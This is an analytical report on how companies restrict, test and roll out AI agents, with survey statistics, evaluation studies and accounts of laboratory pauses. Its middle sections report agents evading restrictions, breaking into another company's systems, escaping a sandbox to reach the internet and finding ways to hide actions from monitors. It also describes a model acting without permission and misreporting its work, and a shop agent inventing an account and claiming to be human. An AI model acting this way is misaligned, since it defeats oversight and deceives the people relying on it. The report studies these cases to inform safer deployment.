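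Of the surveyed agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers fix the order of the main tasks in advance. One of these agents helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It decides only how to carry out each task. Many of these systems are therefore close to what Anthropic calls workflows. Only one of the 20 agents explores freely. It does so in a sandbox sealed off from live systems, and the company checks its work automatically before using it.

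Frequent stops limit how far an error can spread. At the 99% success rate per step assumed earlier, an agent completes a 50-step task 61% of the time. Suppose a person checks the work after every ten steps and repairs 65% of the failures, the share of wrong answers that participants spotted with the better display in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Each block of ten steps then succeeds with probability 0.904 + 0.096 × 0.65 = 0.966, and the whole task succeeds 84% of the time, but someone has to check the work five times per task.

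The interviewed teams also restrict what agents can change. One agent investigates faults in computer systems but can only write a report, and an engineer decides what to do. Others work through an interface that hides most of the live system, or have the same permissions as the employee they serve. Giving an agent an employee's permissions is safe only if those permissions are narrow, and at Amazon they were broader than intended.

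### What a company gives up

These restrictions limit what an agent can do. The retailer could let its agent choose its own steps for all 10,000 refund requests, with a 2% failure rate. Or it could fix the sequence of steps and send any request that doesn't fit to the staff. Suppose the fixed sequence covers 7,000 requests and fails on 1% of them. The unrestricted agent earns $20,000 a month, as before. At the same saving of $4 per request and cost of $100 per failure, the restricted agent earns 7,000 × $4 − 70 × $100 = $21,000, even though it handles fewer requests. If a failure costs less than about $92, the unrestricted agent earns more.

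Few of the interviewed teams chose a weaker model to make their agent safer. In 17 of the 20 case studies they used closed models, which outsiders can't download and run, and ten teams named the best versions of Claude or OpenAI's models at the time. They said the running costs were negligible compared with the pay of the experts whose time the agent saved. In Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), Arun Ramchandran, head of the engineering company QBurst, instead advises most companies to use cheaper, less capable models for now. At a refund desk, a weaker model would probably misread more messages, and a payment cap works equally well with a strong model.

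In 14 of the 20 cases, the team used the model without training it further on the company's own material. Such training can improve results, but the company has to repeat it whenever the supplier replaces the model. Even written instructions may stop working with a new model, so some teams keep the old one running alongside it. Simple methods make it easier to benefit from later progress in AI, which means a higher ρ in Tewari's model.

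Many companies also accept slow answers. About two thirds of the surveyed systems may take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 agents in the case studies can work in the background. Some process requests in hourly or overnight batches. Interviewed teams said that agents that take minutes still finish about ten times faster than people. A retailer that holds its refunds until the evening also relies on delay being acceptable.

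Of the surveyed agents, 52% mainly serve a company's own employees and 40% serve customers. Interviewed teams said they start with employees because mistakes do less harm there and a knowledgeable colleague is close by to catch them. Even agents for outside users usually assist an expert who makes the final decision. At the refund desk, the agent could begin by proposing decisions to the staff, who would still answer the customers. The retailer would save less than $4 a request, but a wrong proposal would cost it nothing if an employee rejected it.

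### Few fixed tests and many human checks

In 15 of the 20 case studies, the team had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers). These teams compared versions of the agent on different groups of users, collected feedback and watched the agent in use. Two of the interviewed teams had spent months collecting and labeling test data. Another team adapts its agent so much to each client that a common test would be of little use.

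It can also take a long time to learn whether an answer was right. A programmer can run a program's tests in minutes, but the developers of the insurance agent discover some mistakes only when money is lost or a patient's approval is late. A refund desk has a similar problem with wrongful refusals, because a customer who gives up and shops elsewhere leaves no record of the mistake.

Five teams built a benchmark. One had experts write the answers from scratch, and the other four used existing material such as support tickets and logs. A retailer with a year of refund requests on file could build a benchmark from those records. Only 39% of the surveyed teams compared their agent with the software or people it might replace.

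People do much of the checking. Among the survey responses on this question, 74% reported human evaluation, 52% a language model as grader, and 42% fixed rules. All the interviewed teams that use a model as grader combine it with human review. The grader scores its confidence in each answer, and the software sends doubtful answers to experts along with a random sample of the confident ones. Without the random sample, nobody would notice a kind of mistake that the grader is always confident about.

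### What the sample can support

The 74% figure counts every respondent who chose human evaluation, and respondents could choose several methods. Pan and colleagues describe these agents as relying primarily on human evaluation, but the figure doesn't show that they rely on it more than on other methods.

Survey questions were optional, so the percentages are based on different numbers of answers. The last column of the table gives the 95% range for each figure, calculated as if the systems were a random sample.

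| Finding | Share | Number of systems | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 | 56–79% |
| Human evaluation | 74% | 31 | 57–86% |
| No benchmark | 75% | 20 | 53–89% |
| Fixed order of main tasks | 80% | 20 | 58–92% |
| Employees as the main users | 52% | 67 | 40–64% |

The true uncertainty is larger, because the sample wasn't random. The researchers found participants through their professional contacts, an online course and events for people who build agents, and most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas. Some companies also bar their staff from taking part. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

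The choice of systems limits the study's conclusions even more. The main results cover only agents that reached a pilot or regular use, so they leave out any company that imposed the same restrictions and still failed. The study is good evidence that working agents are usually restricted, but weaker evidence that the restrictions made them work. Research prototypes do take more steps than the deployed agents, so developers may reduce the number of steps before launch, but prototypes also tend to have different tasks.

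A larger survey from 2026 points the same way. Infosys, an IT services company, and the advisory firm HfS Research collected answers from 500 large organizations. According to Business Standard, almost 60% said that their most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks, and 16% reported deployment across the whole company. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. (In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of agents retrieve confidential data, but an agent can do that with narrow access, for instance to one customer's orders.)

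Infosys earns money by helping companies adopt new technology, so it benefits from the explanation that poor governance and data access hold them back. That explanation therefore deserves more doubt than the finding that most companies keep their agents on narrow work. Two surveys with different sponsors and questions reached that finding, and it is the best-supported claim about current practice.

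### Agents withdrawn after launch

The figures on failed deployments come from sponsors with more at stake. Sinch, which sells communications software, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in 10 countries. According to *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, 74% said their company had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch. Among companies with the most mature governance, the share was 81%. The most common reason was exposure of customer data, followed by invented answers or risk to the brand. In 16% of cases, the company couldn't work out what had gone wrong.

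Sinch's product chief, Daniel Morris, says that the most advanced companies aren't failing less but "seeing failures sooner". This is plausible because a company that doesn't look for leaks won't withdraw an agent that leaks. But companies with mature governance may simply have more agents. If each agent has a 10% chance of being withdrawn, independently of the others, a company with 13 agents has a 75% chance of having withdrawn at least one, and a company with 16 has an 81% chance. Three extra agents would explain the whole difference, even if every company monitored its agents equally well.

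The same calculation shows that 74% of companies could have withdrawn an agent even if nine out of ten agents stayed in service, so the figure is a poor guide to any single agent. It also doesn't distinguish a company that switched an agent off for an afternoon from one that gave up. In the same survey, 62% of companies had agents in production. If both percentages refer to all respondents, at least 12% have withdrawn an agent and now have none in production.

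Sinch also reports that satisfaction with communications infrastructure predicted success better than spending or governance did. But Sinch sells such infrastructure, and customers may be satisfied with it because their agents work. Sinch's findings still support only the modest claim that many large companies have withdrawn at least one agent after launch.

Cawley (2026) reports a more alarming figure in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*. The figure is linked to Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. "Gone rogue" could mean anything from a rude reply to a deleted database, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents cause serious harm.

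The research firm Gartner forecast in June 2025 that over 40% of agentic AI projects would be scrapped by 2027, according to a Reuters report that Pan and colleagues cite. It is too early to judge the forecast. Sinch's survey doesn't confirm it, because a company can withdraw an agent, repair it and launch it again without canceling the project.

### When a laboratory stops its own agent

AI laboratories face the same choice between speed and certainty, but releasing an agent to employees first protects them less than it protects other companies. According to a summary of OpenAI's safety policy in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the risk rises when internal use begins because staff can give a new model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal systems. Most companies in the study by Pan and colleagues give their agents far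 less access.

OpenAI had this problem in 2026 with a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring, it sometimes tried to get around restrictions where earlier models had given up. OpenAI then paused access. Its existing tests had missed this behavior because they were designed for shorter tasks, and nobody had known whether the model would respect its limits over a long one.

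OpenAI's existing controls mainly judged one action at a time. Over a long run, each action can look acceptable while the sequence produces a result nobody would have approved. At a refund desk, for example, ten refunds of $90 to the same customer would each pass a $100 limit but add up to $900. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the run until the user has reviewed it. It also turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer.

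To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is weaker evidence than a test on held-out cases, because OpenAI had used failures of this kind to improve the system. OpenAI also notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behavior, so a replay may show no problems just by chance.

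OpenAI restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It does not quantify what was lost during the pause. After access resumed, the first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious and interrupted users' legitimate work.

### Two weeks without some training, then eleven days

OpenAI fixed the safeguards for one model but still had failures elsewhere. In July, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Before then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

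OpenAI first responded by stopping research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of executing code, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Other research and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune (2026).

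A second uncertainty concerned Astra, a model OpenAI was developing. On August 7, the company concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety rules. At this level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" this level, but it tightened monitoring at once instead of waiting for a final result. Acting early is sensible when the possible harm is much greater than the burden of a few weeks' extra caution.

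OpenAI says the new security measures caused "great cost and delays" but gives no total. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the break-in alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Monitoring also uses computing power for as long as it runs. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the number of chips is fixed, work that took ten weeks would then take twelve. Permanent monitoring would delay such work as much as the two-week pause every ten weeks, though the overhead varies from one kind of work to another.

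OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, once its new requirements were in place. On September 20, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

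This condition doesn't specify a test or a required score. OpenAI did test its research environments by having teams of agents try to escape from them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on October 1 without internet access. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. A more capable model might find a route that these agents missed.

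In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found problems, including a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since repaired every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs when they reported in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI therefore based its final decision to resume training largely on its own evidence.

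OpenAI has also made it faster to stop an agent. In August, it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. By November, according to IT之家, OpenAI had a control that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. This shortens only the delay after the command, and an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone gives it, as when PocketOS lost its databases in nine seconds.

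### A limited release and a shelved one

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said it would release the model anyway, with restrictions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) supports this decision with several test results. In simulated tests that offered a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a task, an earlier model tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. In another test, people or programs tried to talk the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the earlier model.

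If 100 tests produced no attempt, the true rate could still be 3% by the 3/n rule. In the refusal test, the model did not refuse 8.5% of requests, which other safeguards would have to catch. OpenAI limited the possible harm by offering advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers at first. It planned to widen access for defenders later and to give everyone else a version that refuses more.

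OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop ordinary customers' legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user can review a paused action and continue, but when a company's own software calls the model, the task stops. If a refund task stops just after the payment is made, retrying it could pay the customer twice, the same risk as after a timeout.

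Four weeks later, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes went ahead without asking permission and was less reliable at explaining what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

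A company that looked only at the success rate might have preferred this model. For example, a refund agent might find its payment blocked, give the customer unauthorized store credit, and report an ordinary refund. The customer is happy and the case is closed, but the retailer's accounts are wrong and nobody knows. To detect this, testers have to count unauthorized actions and false reports separately from failures.

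Shelving the model probably cost OpenAI much less than abandoning it completely would have, because OpenAI could still use the work it had already paid for. It planned to use the same base model for later versions and train it further to correct the behavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore got an improved model about two and a half to seven weeks later than they would have gotten the original in an October launch.

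### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic delayed training its next major model as a precaution, although no particular incident had prompted it. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that training would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It was uncertain whether the company could protect the model's parameters from theft and make the model behave as intended.

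*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 of the company's technical employees moved from developing more capable models to safety work. If they stay for only six weeks, they will do about 12 person-years of safety work. Amodei described delays in launching models as "costly", but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has put a price on them. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic went public, when the pressure to grow was presumably strong.

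Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although it had kept updating its existing models in the preceding months. Earlier in November, the company said it had tightened the rules for its own tests and temporarily stopped some tests in which models had internet access, according to *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame.

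The training delay is planned to end in January, while OpenAI's September pause was to end when a condition was met. A fixed date makes planning easier, but it can arrive before the safety work has succeeded. A condition avoids this problem only if it is specific enough for someone to tell when the company hasn't met it, and "when we are confident" is too vague for that.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future ones. If nothing else is known about a system, 14 days of use without a failure give only an even chance of another 14 without one, according to Littlewood and Strigini's formula. Anthropic could learn much more in the same time by running tests designed to provoke rare failures.

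Some future models may not be released. According to Exame, the news site Axios interviewed more than two dozen people who knew of the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The options included keeping future models in-house and stopping the training of more advanced versions, but neither company had announced such a decision for its next generation as a whole. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the risk, which is consistent with OpenAI's experience in July.

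### What the law adds

The companies made these decisions largely by their own rules. In September 2026, Anthropic and several other AI companies signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own models. The agreement is voluntary, so a company that decides a delay is too expensive can still go ahead. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget.

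Amodei wants compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outside organizations. He also wants a legal ban on training or releasing models above certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match. Such rules would make a company's competitors wait too. If the law required every retailer to test its refund agent for two months, the delay would still cost the refund desk $40,000 in lost savings, but no rival could win the retailer's customers by skipping the tests.

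## How can testing continue into live use, and how much delay does it add?

A two-month delay costs the retailer $40,000. The retailer can shorten the delay by doing part of the testing in live use, with the agent handling a few real requests while staff handle the rest. It would need live testing anyway, because an agent's score on a fixed set of cases often differs from its results with real customers.

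### Why test scores and live results differ

Many tests of customer-service agents, including τ-bench, use a second language model to play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one.

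The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. A real customer might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulator tends to give the full name, email address, order number and date at once. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer that gave a phone number before the agent asked for it, so the test no longer showed whether the agent could collect the information it needed.

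The agent failed 36.4% of the time with people and 22.2% of the time with the most favorable simulator, a ratio of 1.6. If the refund agent's 2% failure rate came from a simulated test and rose by the same ratio with real customers, it would be 3.3%, and the agent's value would fall from $20,000 a month to about $7,000. The ratio could be quite different at a refund desk, because the participants were acting out a role and had none of their own money at stake.

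The choice of simulator also changes the score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that a GPT-4o agent succeeded on 67% of τ-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. When real people played the customer on 18 of the tasks, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A refund agent with a similar gap could have a good average score while serving some customers much worse than others.

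Test cases can also be tidier than real ones. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, gave agents 150 tasks in a simulated computer shop built by their employer, Surge AI. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing, and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. In another task, a customer wanted a refund because his son had used his card without permission, and mentioned that the package had arrived. GPT-5 read the message but failed to classify it as a return. The best model available in December 2025 failed about 40% of the tasks. Newer models may do better, but a retailer that cleans up its test data would miss such errors.

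The retailer also can't rely on a published score for the model it rents, because the same model can score differently in different software. In *AlphaEval* (2026), a test with tasks from companies' real work, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 when it ran in Claude Code and 53 when it ran in Codex.

### Work that passes the test and still isn't usable

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a public software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Each change was an attempt to solve one of the 500 real programming issues in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the changes had passed its automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

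The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes in the study, even though their projects had already accepted them. METR therefore measured the agents against the human rate. After this adjustment, the agents' success rates were 24 percentage points lower on average than the automated tests indicated, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were only badly written, but others broke a different part of the program or failed to fix the problem.

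METR points out that the agents had a single attempt, while a human programmer can revise a change after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since. Automated tests will probably still miss some faults, because they check only what someone thought to include. For example, a refund agent might pay the right amount but leave the order marked as "not returned", so the warehouse sends the customer a reminder a week later.

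Graders can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests taken from public projects were written to check one particular change, so they may reject a valid solution. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the people playing customers considered 71% of the runs that τ-bench marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of the runs it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The customers could be wrong too, because they can't see the airline's database, and some of τ-bench's answer keys contain errors.

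Customer satisfaction may not show a retailer whether its agent completed the task. In *GAUGE*, a study from Amazon, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so the ratings gave no information about success. Among deliberately weakened agents, the highest rating went to one whose conversation broke off in the middle of the task.

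A language model with access to the agent's tool calls and the company's policy did better. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, it ranked the worse one higher in 31% of pairs. A retailer can use such a model to reject a bad agent, but not to choose between agents with success rates of 97% and 98%.

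### What a live trial added in Project Vend

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, published Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the next step, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025.

Besides giving away discounts, the agent told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and sold metal cubes for less than they cost. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, the agent announced the end of discount codes, then brought them back within days. On the night of March 31, it began claiming to be a person, and the next morning it promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic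 doesn't know what triggered this, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing a test case for it in advance.

The second phase used newer models and better tools, and weeks with a loss became rare. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on this phase, one of the most effective changes was making the agent follow a procedure that required it to check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. But Anthropic changed many things at once, so it's unclear how much each one helped.

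After the agent acting as "CEO" was introduced, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. But a manager who tracked only discounts, which fell by about 80%, would have considered the change a success.

Anthropic's employees eventually lost interest in tricking the agent, so the company took it to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The number of reported problems can therefore fall because testers are bored, even if the agent is as easy to fool as before.

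### From past cases to real customers

Engineers usually introduce automated systems in stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends offline tests and simulations, then replay, shadow running and a limited live release. Full release comes only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the procedure for going back to the old system. The stages could look like this at the refund desk.

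| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Wrong decisions on familiar requests | Customers' reactions, kinds of request missing from the records | At most 20 errors in 1,000 held-out cases |
| Shadow running | Trouble with live data and this month's requests | Effects of the agent's own messages and payments | The same limit on new requests |
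| Internal users | Weaknesses that inventive people find | How ordinary customers and professional fraudsters behave | New testers find no serious failure that the caps don't cover |
| Small share of live cases | Problems in real conversations and payments | Rare faults, slow consequences | The agent passes a test that allows daily checks |
| Wider release | Rarer faults, problems on busy days | Faults rarer than the traffic can show | None, because monitoring continues |

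The limit of 20 errors is based on an assumed staff error rate of 3%. An agent with the same error rate would pass less than 5% of the time. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would pass slightly more than half the time, so the retailer may have to test a good agent on more cases.

#### Replay and shadow running

In a replay, the new agent works through old requests and receives the tool results recorded at the time, a method that *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls "mock" replay. The agent has no connection to the live systems, so it can't send any payments. But if it looks up something nobody looked up at the time, no recorded result exists. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that old records also leave out work that never entered the queue. At the refund desk, this would include requests from customers who gave up on the form.

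Replay is practical for an agent that changes often. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a deployed customer-service agent whose developers replay past cases before they adopt any update.

In shadow running, the agent processes real requests as they arrive, but the software records its actions without carrying them out, and staff make the actual decisions. The payment tool returns a dummy confirmation. The retailer can compare the agent's decisions with the staff's and have a senior employee settle the disagreements. This tests the agent on current requests and live order data without risking any money. It works badly for long conversations, because the customer is answering the employee's questions and not the agent's.

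*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment on software upgrades for embodied agents, which control robots or other physical machines. Isolated tests found 60% of the detected faults, and the other 40% appeared only in shadow running. Faulty retries never appeared in the isolated tests because they depended on live timing. Shadow running could therefore help a desk worried about timeouts, but the experiment was apparently a simulation, so the 40% figure may not apply to refunds.

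*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes shadow running in a real system, though the component being tested was a program that checks an agent's output for fabrications. On its first run, the program raised a false alarm because about ten sources legitimately repeated the same star-rating field. In live use, this alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the problem the same day, and the next 26 days passed without an alarm. By the 3/n rule, that record is still compatible with about an 11% chance of a false alarm each day.

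*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow running for language model features in high-risk medical and research software because it has been useful for other AI systems. It also suggests limited releases with stopping rules set in advance.

#### Internal users and the first live cases

Employees can pose as customers, or staff can decide whether to accept the agent's proposals. Posing as customers tests how the agent handles a conversation, which shadow running can't do. Project Vend suggests replacing the testers regularly and including some from outside the company. At the refund desk, a few testers could be people who have investigated refund fraud.

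The best-documented live release of a similar agent comes from Nubank, a digital bank with over 100 million customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers "Where is my card?" and can order a replacement. The bank dropped unpromising versions after offline tests, released each of the others to 1% of customers, and then raised the share. Versions with fewer failures offline also did better in live use. Those that cut the offline failure rate by 20 to 25 points raised customers' satisfaction score by up to 37 points, while a version with little offline improvement made almost no difference live.

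This is evidence that offline tests can predict live results, but it comes from the bank itself. Later versions gained tools to track and replace cards, which the first version lacked. Those tools would improve both the offline and live scores even if the offline tests measured little else. The bank never released the versions that did worst offline, so nobody knows whether customers would have disliked them. Satisfaction is also a doubtful measure of success, given the results from Bodhwani and colleagues. The 29-point rise in the share of customers who got help without a human agent is more convincing, because customers whose problem remains usually ask for a person.

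*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) gives three conditions for an offline score to predict the result of a live experiment. The score must measure the outcome the company cares about, respond to real differences between agents, and come from cases that preserve those differences. A politeness score for a refund agent would fail the first condition, even if it measured politeness accurately.

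None of this evidence compares companies that release agents in stages with similar companies that release them all at once, so the case for staged release is based partly on long practice with ordinary software and partly on arithmetic.

### How long does a fault take to appear?

Suppose the agent has a fault that affects 0.5% of requests at random. By the 3/n rule, the fault has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 600 requests. The table shows how long it takes the agent to handle 600 requests when it gets different shares of the refund desk's traffic. The lost savings are calculated on the assumption that the agent is worth $2 a request, as before.

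| Share of live requests | Requests per month | Time to handle 600 | Savings lost in that time | Failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 6 months | $119,000 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 500 | 36 days | $23,000 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 18 days | $11,000 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 2 days | $0 | 12 |

Giving the agent only a small share of requests doesn't reduce the number of failures needed to discover the fault. The first failure comes, on average, at the 200th request, whether the agent reaches it in a day or in two months, and by then the fault has harmed one customer.

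A small share limits how many customers are affected between the first failure and the moment someone notices. If that takes a week, about 12 customers are affected at full release and probably none at 1%. The retailer can get much the same benefit by noticing sooner. At full release, a fault noticed within a day affects 1.7 customers on average, not many more than the 1.2 affected in a week at a 10% share. Noticing sooner is possible for double payments, which accounting software can detect overnight, but not for wrongful refusals, which may look like correct decisions until a customer complains.

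If a reviewer recognizes only half of the failures, the retailer needs about 1,200 requests, rather than 600, for a 95% chance of finding one. Faults that affect only a small group of orders take even longer to find. If gift-card orders make up 1% of requests, the agent handles about two of them a month.

Staged release is most useful against mistakes that affect many requests. If an agent misreads the policy and refuses every valid claim, it would wrong 267 customers a day at full release and about three a day when it handles 1% of requests. The retailer can find such a mistake in days rather than six months. In three days at 1%, the agent handles ten requests, and a mistake that affects 30% of requests has a 97% chance of appearing at least once.

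The retailer could therefore spend three days at 1% and 18 days at 10% before releasing the agent fully. With a week of replay and a week of shadow running beforehand, and employees posing as customers during those two weeks, the whole sequence takes five weeks. It costs about $22,000 in lost savings, a little over half the cost of a two-month delay. The length of most of the live part depends on traffic. A shop with a tenth of the requests would need six months at 10% to handle the same 600, so it would do better to rely on shadow running, which uses all of its requests.

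The live cases have to be a random sample. If the software gives the agent only simple requests, or only customers who agree to deal with an AI, good results may not carry over to other cases. The software should also assign cases by customer rather than by message, so that someone who writes twice doesn't get two different decision-makers.

### Checking the results every day

A manager who watches a live trial will want to stop it as soon as the results look bad, or expand it as soon as they look good. But ordinary statistical tests assume that people look at the data only once, at the end. If a manager compares the agent with the staff ten times as results come in, and stops the first time the difference is significant at the 5% level, the manager will find a significant difference about 19% of the time even when there is no real one.

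A sequential test allows for repeated looks. In the classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, the retailer chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 2%, and an unacceptable one, say 4%. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each request, it multiplies the score by how much more likely that outcome would be at 4% than at 2%:

after a failure: 0.04 / 0.02 = 2

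after a success: 0.96 / 0.98 = 0.98

The retailer withdraws the agent if the score reaches 20 and expands the release if it falls to 1/20. If the agent's true failure rate is 2%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the manager checks it. Five failures in a row are enough to stop the trial. An agent that never fails passes after 146 requests, and each failure adds about 34 more.

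The test takes about 430 requests on average for an agent that fails 2% of the time, compared with about 760 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. At a 10% share, this cuts the trial from 23 days to 13. But someone has to establish quickly whether each request succeeded. If the retailer waits for complaints to reveal wrongful refusals, the score will look too good for the first few weeks.

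The guarantee also assumes that failures are independent. If an agent misreads one clause of the policy, several related failures may stop the trial even though the agent's long-run failure rate is acceptable. The manager would probably want to know about the misreading anyway.

After full release, the score needs to be reset to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method known as a cumulative sum chart. Otherwise, a month of good results would drive it so close to zero that, if the failure rate then doubled, the score would take about 25 days to climb back to 20. The threshold also has to be higher, because a chart that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms should occur less than once a year at the refund desk, and the chart would usually detect a doubled failure rate in two to three days.

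### When the supplier changes the model

When Nubank moved its card agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customers' information before answering. GPT-4.1 had done this without being told to, while GPT-5 followed its instructions more literally. Gupta and colleagues fixed the problem by adding an explicit instruction to use the tools first. The GPT-5 version then did better with customers than the GPT-4.1 version, though its answers were longer. Nubank runs its full set of tests before every model change.

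Bodhwani and colleagues also recommend rechecking the judge whenever the model, instructions or tools change, instead of on a fixed schedule. Customers are starting to demand similar checks. In *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, Murphy (2026) reports seven technology leaders' concerns about the coming year.

A full retest after every small change can be expensive, so companies look for shortcuts. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied 574 test runs of a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Choosing each question according to the agent's earlier answers made it possible to estimate its full score from 200 questions, 38.5% of the total, with an average error of about one percentage point. The method that went into use was simpler and relied on a fixed selection of questions balanced by difficulty.

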